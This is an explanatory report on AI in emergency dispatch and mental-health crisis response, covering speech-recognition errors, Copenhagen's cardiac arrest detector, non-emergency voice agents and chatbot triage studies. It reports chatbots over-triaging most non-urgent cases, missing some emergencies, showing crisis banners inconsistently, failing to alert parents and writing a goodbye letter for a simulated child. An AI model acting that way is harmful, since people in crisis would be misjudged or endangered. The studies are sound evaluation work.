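A voice system works in four steps. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and a language model or a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) interprets it. The system then replies aloud or, if a human is handling the call, shows an alert on the screen. The last step is escalation. An early mistake can cause errors in every later step. If each step handled 97% of emergencies correctly and the mistakes were unrelated, the whole system would correctly handle 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or about 89%. A real system can do better if a later question corrects a misheard word.

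Researchers usually measure the first step by its word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Word error rate gives every word equal weight. If a caller says "he is not breathing" and the software writes "he is breathing", one of the four words is missing, so the error rate is 25%. If the caller says "um, my, my dad's collapsed" and the software drops the "um" and the repeated "my", the error rate is 40%, but nothing important is lost. A centre choosing a system should therefore check how often it gets negatives, addresses and symptoms right.

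Published error rates for transcribing emergency calls are high. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes a test on simulated French calls in which OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 35.8%. Further training on dispatch conversations reduced another model's error rate from 24.8% to 16.1%. In a separate study, the best of three models got 42.1% of words wrong, yet a classifier still sorted the calls into four types of complaint with moderate success. A transcript with many errors may be good enough to identify a call about chest pain but useless for taking down an address. Most of these speech models are several years old, and current ones are probably more accurate.

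Noise, accents and distress make speech harder to recognise. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) notes that a tool for detecting cardiac arrest on Copenhagen's emergency calls had difficulty with callers who spoke in a dialect, had an accent or did not speak Danish. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024), a review of 62 studies, found that language barriers also delayed human call-takers in recognising the arrest, getting CPR started and even getting the address. Translation software could shorten those delays, but it could also mistranslate a critical phrase such as "not breathing".

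Several people may also be talking at once. A woman on the phone might shout "Is he breathing?", and her son might answer "No" from across the room. The software has to pick up the "No" and connect it to the question. Only one of the 18 studies in Lee and colleagues' review used software that separates speakers. A voice agent also has to detect when the caller has finished speaking. It can cut off somebody who has paused halfway through an address if it replies too soon, but if it waits too long, the caller may think the line has dropped.

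Location errors are especially dangerous because they can carry over when a call is transferred. *Meet AVA*, a page from CRESA, the emergency call centre for Clark County, Washington, explains that details the AI agent has gathered move with the call so that callers don't have to repeat themselves. This saves time if the details are right, but if the agent has written 15 Elm Street instead of 50, the call-taker receives the wrong house number. Call-takers should therefore read the address back to the caller before relying on it.

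Finally, an AI system needs enough computing capacity to handle every call. During the Copenhagen trial, the detection software processed only 169,049 of 226,130 emergency calls because its servers were too small. The calls still reached call-takers, so the trial lost data but callers were no worse off. If an agent that answers the phone itself failed in the same way, callers could have nobody to talk to.

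### Copenhagen's cardiac arrest detector

Researchers in Copenhagen tested a tool made by the Danish company Corti, first on old recordings and then on live calls, and then examined its mistakes. The tool transcribes a call and estimates the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. On live calls, it updates the estimate every second and can alert the call-taker once the probability passes a set threshold. It cannot ask the caller questions.

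The first study, *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019), ran the software retrospectively on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 involved a cardiac arrest. The software recognised 772 of the arrests, including 117 that the call-takers missed. The call-takers recognised 665, including 10 that the software missed.

The second study, the trial, ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The software was about as accurate on live calls as on the recordings, which is a good sign because many models do worse on new data.

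| | Software, 2014 recordings | Call-takers, 2014 recordings | Software, live calls | Call-takers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arrests recognised | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Share of other calls correctly ruled out | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The software was also faster on the recordings, with a median of 44 seconds against 54 for the call-takers. Part of that difference may come from the researchers' timing method. They stopped timing the call-taker when somebody on the call mentioned a cardiac arrest, CPR or a defibrillator, and an experienced nurse may suspect an arrest some seconds before saying so.

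### What happened when call-takers saw the alerts

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a tool that finds more arrests, and finds them sooner, helps the people using it. The study randomly assigned 5,242 calls that the software had flagged to two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the call-taker's main screen. In the other, the software recorded the time of the alert but didn't display it.

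The researchers then removed false alerts, calls where CPR had already started, and a few other kinds of calls. That left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | about 103 seconds | about 102 seconds |
| Call-taker began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

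None of these differences was statistically significant. Call-takers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared. The other group recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared.

The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the totals suggests the true effect on recognition was between 2 percentage points worse and 7 points better. Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, based on the gap they had seen in the recordings. But call-takers recognised 90.5% of these arrests unaided, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. Call-takers might also have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests on calls without them, which would have reduced the difference between the groups.

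### Why an accurate alert may change nothing

The simplest explanation is that the software mostly flagged cardiac arrests that call-takers would have recognised anyway. Call-takers missed 54 of the 654 confirmed arrests in the trial, 22 with the alert and 32 without, so any benefit had to come from a small number of difficult calls.

On those calls, a call-taker had good reason to doubt the alert. Of the software's 5,242 alerts, 4,283 (about four in five) were false. Most of the false alerts made little practical difference because the call-taker had sent the full cardiac arrest response anyway. The alerts that contradicted the call-taker matter more. The software produced 1,519 false alerts on calls that got some other response, compared with 54 arrests that call-takers missed, so an alert that contradicted the call-taker was right only about once in 29 times.

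If the call-takers had acted on every alert, they would have found 54 more cardiac arrests over 16 months and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest found. Many people would accept this for a chance to save a life, but a nurse who had just seen several false alerts might understandably ignore the next one.

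The protocol also limited call-takers to ignoring the alert or immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor. Asking about the patient's breathing again might be a better response to a 1-in-29 chance, since it takes a few seconds and ties up no crew, but the trial did not test that option.

Call-takers may also have distrusted the tool because it gave no reason for its alerts. An alert that quoted the caller saying "he's making a funny noise" would give the call-taker something to check. Hildt suggests that poor training, lack of trust and frequent false alerts could all have contributed, but points out that no study has investigated why call-takers disregarded the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given the staff more training. Participants in Adam and colleagues' police experiment also paid little attention to flags, even unbiased ones.

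Call-takers also have to give CPR instructions after recognising an arrest. Those who saw the alert recognised 93% of the arrests but began CPR instructions in only 65% of them. About one caller in ten was not beside the patient. An alert can't fix that, or help a caller who can't get the patient onto the floor.

### The calls the software got wrong

In the third study, *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), trained auditors reviewed the software's errors during the trial period. Among the cardiac arrests it missed, the caller had described a completely different condition in 31% of cases and had reported that the patient was breathing normally in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%.

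Much the same things mislead people. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that callers describe something like a seizure in 4–12% of calls about cardiac arrests, which makes call-takers less likely to recognise the arrest. Software trained on past calls can learn which words tend to accompany an arrest, but it can't see the patient either. If the caller confidently describes a seizure and says the breathing is fine, the transcript contains little evidence of an arrest. A call-taker can get more evidence by asking another question, but Copenhagen's software relied on someone else to ask.

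The false alerts also had understandable causes. In 28% of them, the caller described the patient as unconscious. Another 13% were about people who had clearly been dead for some time. Someone who finds a relative long dead may use many of the same words as someone whose relative has just collapsed, but only the second caller needs CPR instructions.

### "Yes, he's breathing"

Breathing causes so much confusion because many people keep gasping after their heart stops, which doctors call agonal breathing. In the studies that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues reviewed, it occurred in 30–60% of cardiac arrests and was the most commonly mentioned barrier to recognizing them. Patients who gasp are also more likely to survive, so a system that mistakes gasping for normal breathing will miss cardiac arrest in some of the patients with the best chance of being saved.

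In *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025) listened to 375 calls to the ambulance service in Western Australia to find out what callers say. Call-takers had sent a crew to a suspected cardiac arrest in every case, and crews confirmed an arrest in 320. The researchers sorted the callers' descriptions into 23 categories, and many callers used more than one.

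| What the caller said about the patient | Calls | Crew confirmed an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Dead, or gone | 92 | 97.8% |
| Not breathing | 265 | 86.8% |
| Blue or purple | 23 | 82.6% |
| Not sure about the breathing | 56 | 76.8% |
| Yes, breathing | 32 | 68.8% |
| Gasping | 11 | 63.6% |
| Barely breathing | 11 | 63.6% |
| Laboured breathing | 9 | 55.6% |

Most surprisingly, more than two-thirds of the patients in the "yes, breathing" row were in cardiac arrest. The study included only calls where the call-taker already suspected an arrest, so this proportion can't be generalized to all unconscious patients described as breathing. Something else in the conversation must have raised that suspicion. In 15 of the 32 calls, the caller also said that the patient was not breathing, and in 11 the caller added another description to the "yes", such as "barely".

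The finding matters for any system that turns a conversation into a form. If the software asks whether the patient is breathing and records "yeah, sort of, he's taking little breaths" as "breathing: yes", it discards the most important part of the answer, and a call-taker who sees only the form has no reason to question it. The software should record the caller's own words and, when the patient is unconscious, treat anything short of a clear "yes, normally" as a warning sign.

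A list of trigger phrases will not be enough to recognise cardiac arrest. The Medical Priority Dispatch System's script lists phrases such as "barely breathing", "fighting for air" and "making funny noises" as signs of an arrest in an unconscious patient, but Perera and colleagues found that callers' descriptions were far more varied. In England, *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* recorded callers saying "taking the odd breath" and "she's breathing on and off". Modern language models should be better than older classifiers at understanding unfamiliar phrases, and a test set built from real callers' words would show whether they are.

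### How much research used real calls?

Very few studies of AI in ambulance dispatch have tested whether it helps on live calls. Lee and colleagues searched six databases for journal articles published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18 studies. The only two randomised trials were the Copenhagen trial and a trial of software that helped staff decide which lower-priority patients should get the next free ambulance.

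In that second trial, staff chose the right patient first in 68.3% of cases with the software's risk scores and 62.5% without them. The improvement was barely statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in how it was run could have distorted the result. Still, the result differs from Copenhagen's, possibly because a risk score helps staff deciding between several waiting patients more than it helps a call-taker who already has a strong impression of a single caller.

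Two more studies looked back at how a cardiac arrest detector had performed after a service introduced it. One was the Copenhagen error analysis. In the other, the software recognised 86% of arrests and took a median of 72 seconds to do so, compared with 94 seconds for the call-takers.

The largest group, 11 studies, built a model from past records and tested it only on more records from the same source. This is a serious gap because a model can learn one centre's abbreviations, script and mix of patients, and then do badly at another centre. None of the 11 checked calibration either, which is whether predicted risks match how often the problem actually occurs. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of a life-threatening problem, about 20 of them should have one. A centre that sets its alert threshold using badly calibrated risks will get more misses or more false alarms than it expects.

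The results of these 11 studies were also mixed. One model was right in 75.0% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the call-takers. Another was right more often than the call centre's specialists (60.8% against 47.6%). It cut over-triage from 45.7% to 31.1% but raised under-triage from 6.7% to 8.1%.

The other three studies used scenarios or simulated calls. In one, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics on which of several ambulance requests should come first in 76.5% of scenarios, and in 93.8% of those where the whole panel of paramedics agreed. In another, which tested Li and colleagues' dispatch simulator, physicians judged the advice to callers appropriate in 91% of simulated cases. These were the only two studies built around large language models, and neither involved a real caller. The review left out preprints and conference papers, where much AI research first appears, so it may have missed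 some newer work.

Many American counties are now installing AI voice agents to answer calls from the public, but none of the 18 studies tested this kind of system.

### Voice agents on non-emergency lines

Two companies supply most of the agents described here. Aurelian sells one called Ava, and the other company is Axon, which is better known for Tasers and police body cameras. Both companies' agents answer the non-emergency number, while a person still answers 911 calls.

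The agents mostly handle routine work. In two Wisconsin counties, Ava answers questions about court dates, parking fines and other procedures, according to Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin*. In Volusia County, Florida, it takes reports by asking the questions a call-taker would ask, and a staff member reads the result, as FOX 35's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls* describes. Arlington County, Virginia, first used its own system after a violent windstorm, when people were calling about fallen trees, power cuts and broken traffic lights. *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* explains that callers there can leave the automated process at several points and join the queue for a call-taker.

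The number of AI agents handling non-emergency calls is growing quickly. Police in Colorado Springs began testing Axon's agent in April 2026 and announced its launch in September (Smith, 2026, *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*). Boulder's police chose an Axon agent named Ashley (Ankeney, 2026, *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*). Brown County, Wisconsin, whose centre took about 160,000 non-emergency calls in 2025, began using a virtual assistant named Ava in October (WTAQ, 2026, *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*). Salt Lake County's centre set its launch for 4 December (KSL, *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*).

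Callers' safety then depends on when the agent hands over the call. In Clark County, it transfers anyone who describes an emergency or something that needs an immediate response. In Kalamazoo County, Michigan, the agent also transfers the call if it can't understand what the caller needs (Gov1's *Mich. communications center introduces AI ‘dispatcher’ to answer some calls*). This rule is sensible because the emergency itself may make a caller hard to understand, as a stroke can. However, it works only if the agent detects that it hasn't understood. If the software turned slurred speech into a plausible but wrong sentence, the rule wouldn't trigger a transfer.

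Milwaukee Magazine describes the trigger in Wisconsin as a set of "hot words" such as "injuries", "weapons" and "crash". A system that relied only on such words would make mistakes in both directions. It would transfer a driver who wanted a copy of a crash report, which wastes a minute of a call-taker's time. It would also keep talking to the caller whose father "just seems a bit confused", because nothing in that sentence is on the list. Ava's language model may well pick up more than the magazine's short description suggests. Waukesha County's operations manager praises how well it recognises real emergencies, but a manager's endorsement doesn't measure its accuracy.

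Someone also has to answer the transferred call. Kalamazoo's officials expect the agent to be most useful during events such as tornadoes, when staff can't always get to non-emergency calls. Transferred callers are also likely to wait longest then, unless the centre puts the agent's emergency transfers in the same queue as 911 calls.

### What do the reported results measure?

Most published results count calls an agent handled or "resolved", which generally means the call ended without a call-taker. In one of the larger examples, CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that the AI agent Ava handled more than 35,000 calls in Lake County, Indiana, within months. Lake County Emergency Communications answers more than 670,000 calls a year, so 35,000 is about 19 days' worth.

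The share of calls resolved varies greatly. *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from the US government telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes the 911 director of Monterey County, California, on results from April 2024. Aurelian published a case study of its own product in La Crosse County, Wisconsin. FOX 35 based its figure for Volusia County on information from Aurelian and the sheriff's office.

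| County | Reported result | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monterey | 2,920 of 9,635 calls resolved without a call-taker (30%) | The county's 911 director |
| La Crosse | 67% of more than 14,000 calls resolved in the first 70 days | The vendor |
| Volusia | 98.5% of non-emergency reports resolved | The vendor and the sheriff's office |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Monterey's is a share of all calls the system received, while Volusia's is a share of "non-emergency reports", which may exclude calls the agent passed to a human. The agents also do different jobs, and one that is allowed to handle only simple questions will transfer more calls.

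The reported call totals for Volusia's centre don't agree. News 6 (2025) reported on 11 November that the centre had taken more than 72,500 calls in total since the start of August. It also reported daily averages of about 1,000 non-emergency calls and 800 to 1,000 emergency calls, which would come to more than 180,000 over that period. The 72,500 may be the number of calls that Ava answered, or the daily averages may be too high.

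A more basic problem is that a call can count as resolved even when the agent missed an emergency. The call about the confused father would count as resolved if the agent only took a report. A high resolution rate could mean that the agent is very capable or that it transfers too few calls. These figures don't show which, because they include no counts of missed emergencies, late transfers or callers who gave up. Emergencies are rare on a routine line, so an agent could miss most of them and still resolve nearly every call.

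In October 2026, a union representing workers at the 911 centre in Onondaga County, New York, sued to stop the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls, as *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* (2026) reports. The lawsuit reflects a dispute over who should answer the phone and doesn't by itself show that an AI agent has mishandled a call. Brown County's director promised that Ava would not affect staffing levels there.

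To count missed emergencies, a centre has to find out what happened after the call. Copenhagen's researchers did this by matching calls to Denmark's national cardiac arrest registry, which recorded what was wrong with the patient. A county could make a rougher check by looking for people who, within a day of speaking to the agent, rang 911 or needed an ambulance at the same address. Staff could then listen to the recording of the first call and judge whether the agent should have transferred it.

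## How do chatbots respond to a mental health crisis?

No single question settles how urgent a mental health crisis is, whereas call-takers can ask whether a collapsed person is breathing normally. Doctors judge many physical illnesses partly by vital signs, blood tests and scans, but in psychiatry they mostly have to infer urgency from what people say about their thoughts, how quickly they are getting worse and whether they can still look after themselves, as Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. A psychiatrist might also talk to the family and look up the person's history, which a chatbot usually can't do.

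Some people in danger don't ask for help because they don't believe they are ill. What they do ask for can be a symptom, which a chatbot misses if it only answers the question. For example, a man in a manic episode may want advice on selling his house to fund a company, and a woman with paranoid beliefs may ask how to find hidden microphones.

The danger may also emerge slowly. Somebody might write at eleven at night that they can't sleep, at one that they have found a new home for the dog, and at two that everyone will manage fine without them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message can seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a long conversation. The company has admitted that its safeguards can work less well as conversations get longer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI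 Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the effects of harmful conversations with ChatGPT lasted weeks or months for some users, at a time when OpenAI was not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or distress.

Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that, in any given week, 0.15% of its users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is 1.35 million people. The estimate doesn't cover people like the man selling his house, who don't mention suicide.

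### Fifteen chatbots and 112 cases

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested how well chatbots judge urgency when a message contains all the relevant facts. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a danger, such as depression with a risk to the patient's children. GPT-5.4 wrote four cases for each combination, one at each level of urgency, and one of the psychiatrists checked all 112. Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote each case as a message from the patient or from someone worried about them.

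Fifteen models from eight companies had to choose one of four levels of care without asking any questions. A meant self-care or a routine appointment, B an assessment within a week, C an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and D immediate emergency care.

| Correct answer | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, routine | 46% | 54% | not possible |
| B, within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
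| C, within 24–48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| D, immediately | 94% | not possible | 6% |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), choosing C each time. Because the set had only 28 separate emergencies, the margin of error runs from about 2% to 16%. In 763 of the 786 errors (97%), the chatbots recommended more urgent care than the person needed. Most errors were off by one level. Typically, a chatbot told somebody to see a doctor within two days when they could have waited a week.

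Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick made 14 of the 23 misses. Seven models missed none, including all three from OpenAI, but those three got at most 2 of the 28 "within a week" cases right. Across all 15 models, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency more.

The models ranked cases by urgency fairly well, so much of their error came from where each one set the cutoffs between levels. Applying a fixed correction to each model, such as counting its C as a B, raised average accuracy from 51% to 68%, and no model recognised fewer emergencies. The researchers tested these corrections on reworded messages about the same cases, so the gain may be smaller on new cases.

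The 50 clinicians who rated the written summaries also disagreed about these cases. Two clinicians chose the same level 63% of the time, compared with 58% for a clinician and a chatbot. The clinicians often chose a more urgent level than the test's own answer, so some of the apparent over-triage may be reasonable caution. But the chatbots did worse on emergencies when judged by the clinicians' ratings, missing 35 of 430 (8.1%) when an emergency was defined as any case that at least three-quarters of the clinicians had placed at D. These ratings are a rough standard too, because the clinicians spent less than two minutes on each case and only one was recorded as a psychiatrist.

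### What the missed emergencies had in common

All 23 misses came from nine cases, and suicide was not the main danger in any of them. The most frequently missed case was a person with severe panic disorder who had eaten too little for five days, had hardly slept and could not stay safe without supervision. Seven of the 15 chatbots said this could wait a day or two, mainly because the person had no suicide plan, psychosis or obvious physical collapse. Five made the same mistake about a person with advanced dementia who had suddenly become confused and aggressive and was refusing food, fluids and essential medication.

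In 20 of the 23 misses, the chatbot described serious deterioration or harm and still chose C, often because it found no suicidal intent, violence or other familiar sign of an emergency. Qwen3-235B did this with a depressed single parent whose three young children were going without enough food or safe supervision, giving more weight to the parent's lack of intent to self-harm. ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake when it treated an asthma patient's full sentences as reassuring.

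Llama 4 Maverick made the most alarming of the other three errors. A man had tried to force his way into a neighbour's home with a hunting knife and said he would act when released. Its answer described the risk as immediate but chose C. The last two concerned a confused elderly man found on a main road in freezing weather. Both chatbots chose C but recommended immediate hospital care, so a user who read the whole answer might have acted in time.

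The models' stated confidence was high in all 23 misses, as it was in 96% of all answers, so it would not have helped anyone spot the errors. Asking again would rarely have helped either, since the level stayed the same in 91% of cases when the researchers sent the same message three times.

These misses suggest that a chatbot should ask about more than suicidal thoughts. In most of the nine cases, better questions would have been whether the person had eaten and slept, whether anyone was with them, and who was looking after the children.

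### What a single message leaves out

The typical message in this test was 564 words long and contained every fact needed to choose the right level. Real users, like Bean and colleagues' participants, often leave out necessary facts. Someone in crisis might type only "I do not want to be here tomorrow", an example from a former dispatcher's article for Police1. That could be about suicide or a dreaded family visit, and a chatbot would have to ask which. The test prohibited questions, so it can't show whether these models would have asked a good one.

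The test also can't show how a chatbot responds after three hours of conversation, most of which it may have spent agreeing with the user. It used the underlying models rather than the finished products, which add their own instructions and safety checks. These additions could make a consumer chatbot safer than the model alone, or interfere with its judgment.

All the models date from March 2026 or earlier, so the latest ones may do better, although when the study compared older and newer models in four families, recognition of emergencies had changed little and in no consistent direction. Microsoft employs two of the researchers and paid for the clinicians' ratings. The study did not test Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot.

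### The crisis banner that came and went

ChatGPT can show a crisis banner, a separate message with the details of a helpline such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* recorded when a banner appeared for seven patients with suicidal thoughts. Each case had two versions, one with measurements such as blood results and one without. The table shows how many of the 16 responses to each version came with a banner.

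| Patient's situation | Method in mind | With measurements | Without measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts with an identified method | Yes | 0 | 16 |
| New parent, severely short of sleep | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| First suicidal thoughts, under acute stress | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Recent job loss | No | 0 | 0 |
| Antidepressants had not worked | No | 16 | 7 |
| Suicidal thoughts linked to alcohol | No | 0 | 0 |
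| Worsening depression | No | 2 | 0 |

The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses (18%). In the first case, adding measurements made it disappear every time, although blood results don't show whether someone is safe from suicide. The medical data may have made the message look like a routine question about test results. But this can't fully explain the pattern, because adding measurements had the opposite effect in the case of the patient whose antidepressants had failed.

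The banner's appearance also didn't match the level of danger. Two of the three patients with a method in mind never triggered it, while a patient without one triggered it in 23 of 32 responses. Because the 16 messages for each version were nearly identical, the table effectively covers only 14 messages, too few to estimate how often the banner fails.

A reply without a banner could still be good. In the study's clear psychiatric cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in only 1 of 64 responses, and some replies without a banner may have mentioned a helpline in the text. But a distressed person could easily overlook a phone number in the middle of a paragraph, which is a good reason to have a banner.

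### Giving a number or connecting the call

Giving the user a phone number is the simplest form of escalation. ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK, and a directory of helplines elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI says ChatGPT tells them to seek emergency help in the most serious cases. The user stays in control, and a false alarm causes only brief annoyance. But the person then has to make the call, often when calling anyone feels hardest.

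A live transfer would remove some of that effort. The former dispatcher proposes in Police1 that the chatbot offer to connect the user by phone or text to a trained crisis counsellor and pass on a short summary of the conversation, so the user wouldn't have to explain everything again. The counsellor would then decide whether to keep talking, involve a mobile crisis team, or call 911 and involve the police.

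Transferring someone to a helpline is probably the best option if they are willing to talk, but it needs enough counsellors. If 1% of the 1.35 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate accepted a transfer, helplines around the world would receive 13,500 extra contacts a week. A caller who waited 20 minutes for an answer might give up and be less willing to try again.

A cheaper alternative in the same article is a set of buttons for calling 911, calling or texting a crisis line, or sharing the screen with a chosen friend. The chatbot could first ask the user to confirm their address, then show reminders of what to say during the call. This would help someone who is willing to call but afraid they won't know what to say.

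### Alerting a friend or parent

In May 2026, OpenAI added a third option for adults, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user can name one adult as a contact, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the situation, and if they share the concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app.

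OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour. That is too slow for someone about to act on a plan, even if it is fast for a company checking private conversations. OpenAI's help page for the feature, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, states that it is not an emergency service and warns that the contact may not be available. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to check. An alert to a friend should therefore supplement, not replace, a helpline or an ambulance.

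The feature also does nothing for people who haven't set it up. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that the app never mentioned the feature to a new user during sign-up. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work by voice and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. But by then, the person may be too distressed to choose a contact and wait for them to accept.

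ChatGPT has a separate system for teenagers that can alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's. *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a test by campaigners in which ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a simulated child appeared to be in crisis. ChatGPT also wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) had reported a similar failure a month earlier. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk that October (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

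A campaign group has a reason to look for failures, and these results don't show how often alerts fail for real families. They also don't show whether the software missed the danger or the reviewers decided against an alert. Either way, a parent who relies on the feature gets no warning, which may be worse than having no alert feature if the parent takes silence to mean that the child is safe.

### Why a chatbot doesn't call 911

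General chatbots such as ChatGPT can't call or text 911 for a user, according to a former dispatcher writing in Police1. A chat service often has no reliable address, because the user may be on hotel Wi-Fi or hiding their location. Even if the chatbot judges the emergency correctly, a crew can't reach the user without an address. A US call also has to reach the right local centre, and the call-taker needs a number to ring back.

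An opt-in safety profile could solve part of this. The user would enter a verified phone number, a home address and emergency contacts in advance, and agree to share their location in a crisis. Emergency centres could also receive chatbot alerts separately from the queue of calls, as data for a supervisor to assess. Both ideas are only proposals, and neither would stop the software from mistaking a dark joke or a song lyric for a suicide note.

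OpenAI's policy is to contact the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to other people. For self-harm, its stated approach is to point users to help. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many of those referrals led to arrests, or how many users or conversations they came from. So the total alone can't show how often the referrals were justified.

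OpenAI passed on information about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Police held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. If the plans were real, the referral may have saved the child's life. But the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his side of the conversation, not ChatGPT's replies. It is hard to judge whether someone was planning a crime, writing fiction or being led on by the chatbot without reading both sides.

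Extending police referrals to self-harm would be riskier, because the person in danger may have confided in a chatbot to avoid involving anyone else. A visit from armed officers can frighten someone already in crisis. Adam and colleagues' experiment also showed how easily a biased AI recommendation can persuade people to send the police to a Black or Muslim man who needs medical help. But a person who has already taken an overdose may be unable to call anyone, and permission given in advance seems the fairest way to cover that case.

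### Who gets to read the conversation?

Privacy is the main objection to alerts of any kind, since somebody has to read a person's most private messages to decide whether to send one. Trusted Contact limits the loss of privacy. OpenAI says staff review a conversation for the feature only after ChatGPT has told the user about a possible alert, and the contact learns that suicide came up but doesn't see the chat.

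These limits are sensible, but they can't remove the basic conflict. Some people talk to a chatbot because it won't tell their mother. If they learn that it might, they may stop mentioning suicide or switch to a chatbot with no safeguards. Human review also protects users, because a reviewer can catch a false alarm before it reaches a worried friend, so more privacy at that stage would mean more mistaken alerts.

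Even accurate software could make many mistakes. Suppose a detector monitored all 900 million weekly users, found 90% of the 1.35 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 900,000 by mistake. At five minutes a case, checking them all would take about 175,000 hours a week, or roughly 5,000 full-time staff. OpenAI's actual workload for Trusted Contact is smaller because the feature is optional, but the amount of checking required is one reason automatic alerts for all users would be hard to run responsibly.

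### Do people follow the referral?

Very little evidence shows whether people in crisis act on a chatbot's advice to get help. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not measure this, and Reis and colleagues describe mixed results from research on medical disclaimers. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact has had "good adoption" but provided no numbers. Even high sign-up numbers wouldn't show whether contacts respond to alerts or whether users welcome the call.

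The experts NPR interviewed expect people's responses to vary. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, held focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. Participants liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic, is less sure about people who have never told anyone. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may not want to trouble a friend or even a stranger on a helpline.

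Repeating the number won't address that belief. A chatbot could ask what makes calling difficult and respond to the reason, for instance by suggesting a text line to someone who can't face speaking. Persistence seems to help call-takers persuade reluctant callers to start CPR, but nobody knows whether it works as well when the person who needs help refuses it. Companies could begin to find out by counting how many users open the helpline link and, with their permission, asking them a few days later whether they reached anyone.

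## How many missed emergencies and false alarms are acceptable?

A triage system set to escalate more readily will miss fewer emergencies but raise more false alarms. Someone has to decide how many of each to accept, and the usual accuracy figures are a poor guide because they don't show how rare emergencies are on most triage lines.

### A thousand calls to a routine line

In a hypothetical example, a non-emergency line takes 1,000 calls a day, and 20 of them (2%) are emergencies. An AI agent with 95% sensitivity transfers 19 of the 20 to a call-taker and misses one. With 90% specificity, it also transfers 98 of the 980 routine calls. Call-takers receive 117 transfers, and 19 of them (16%) are real emergencies.

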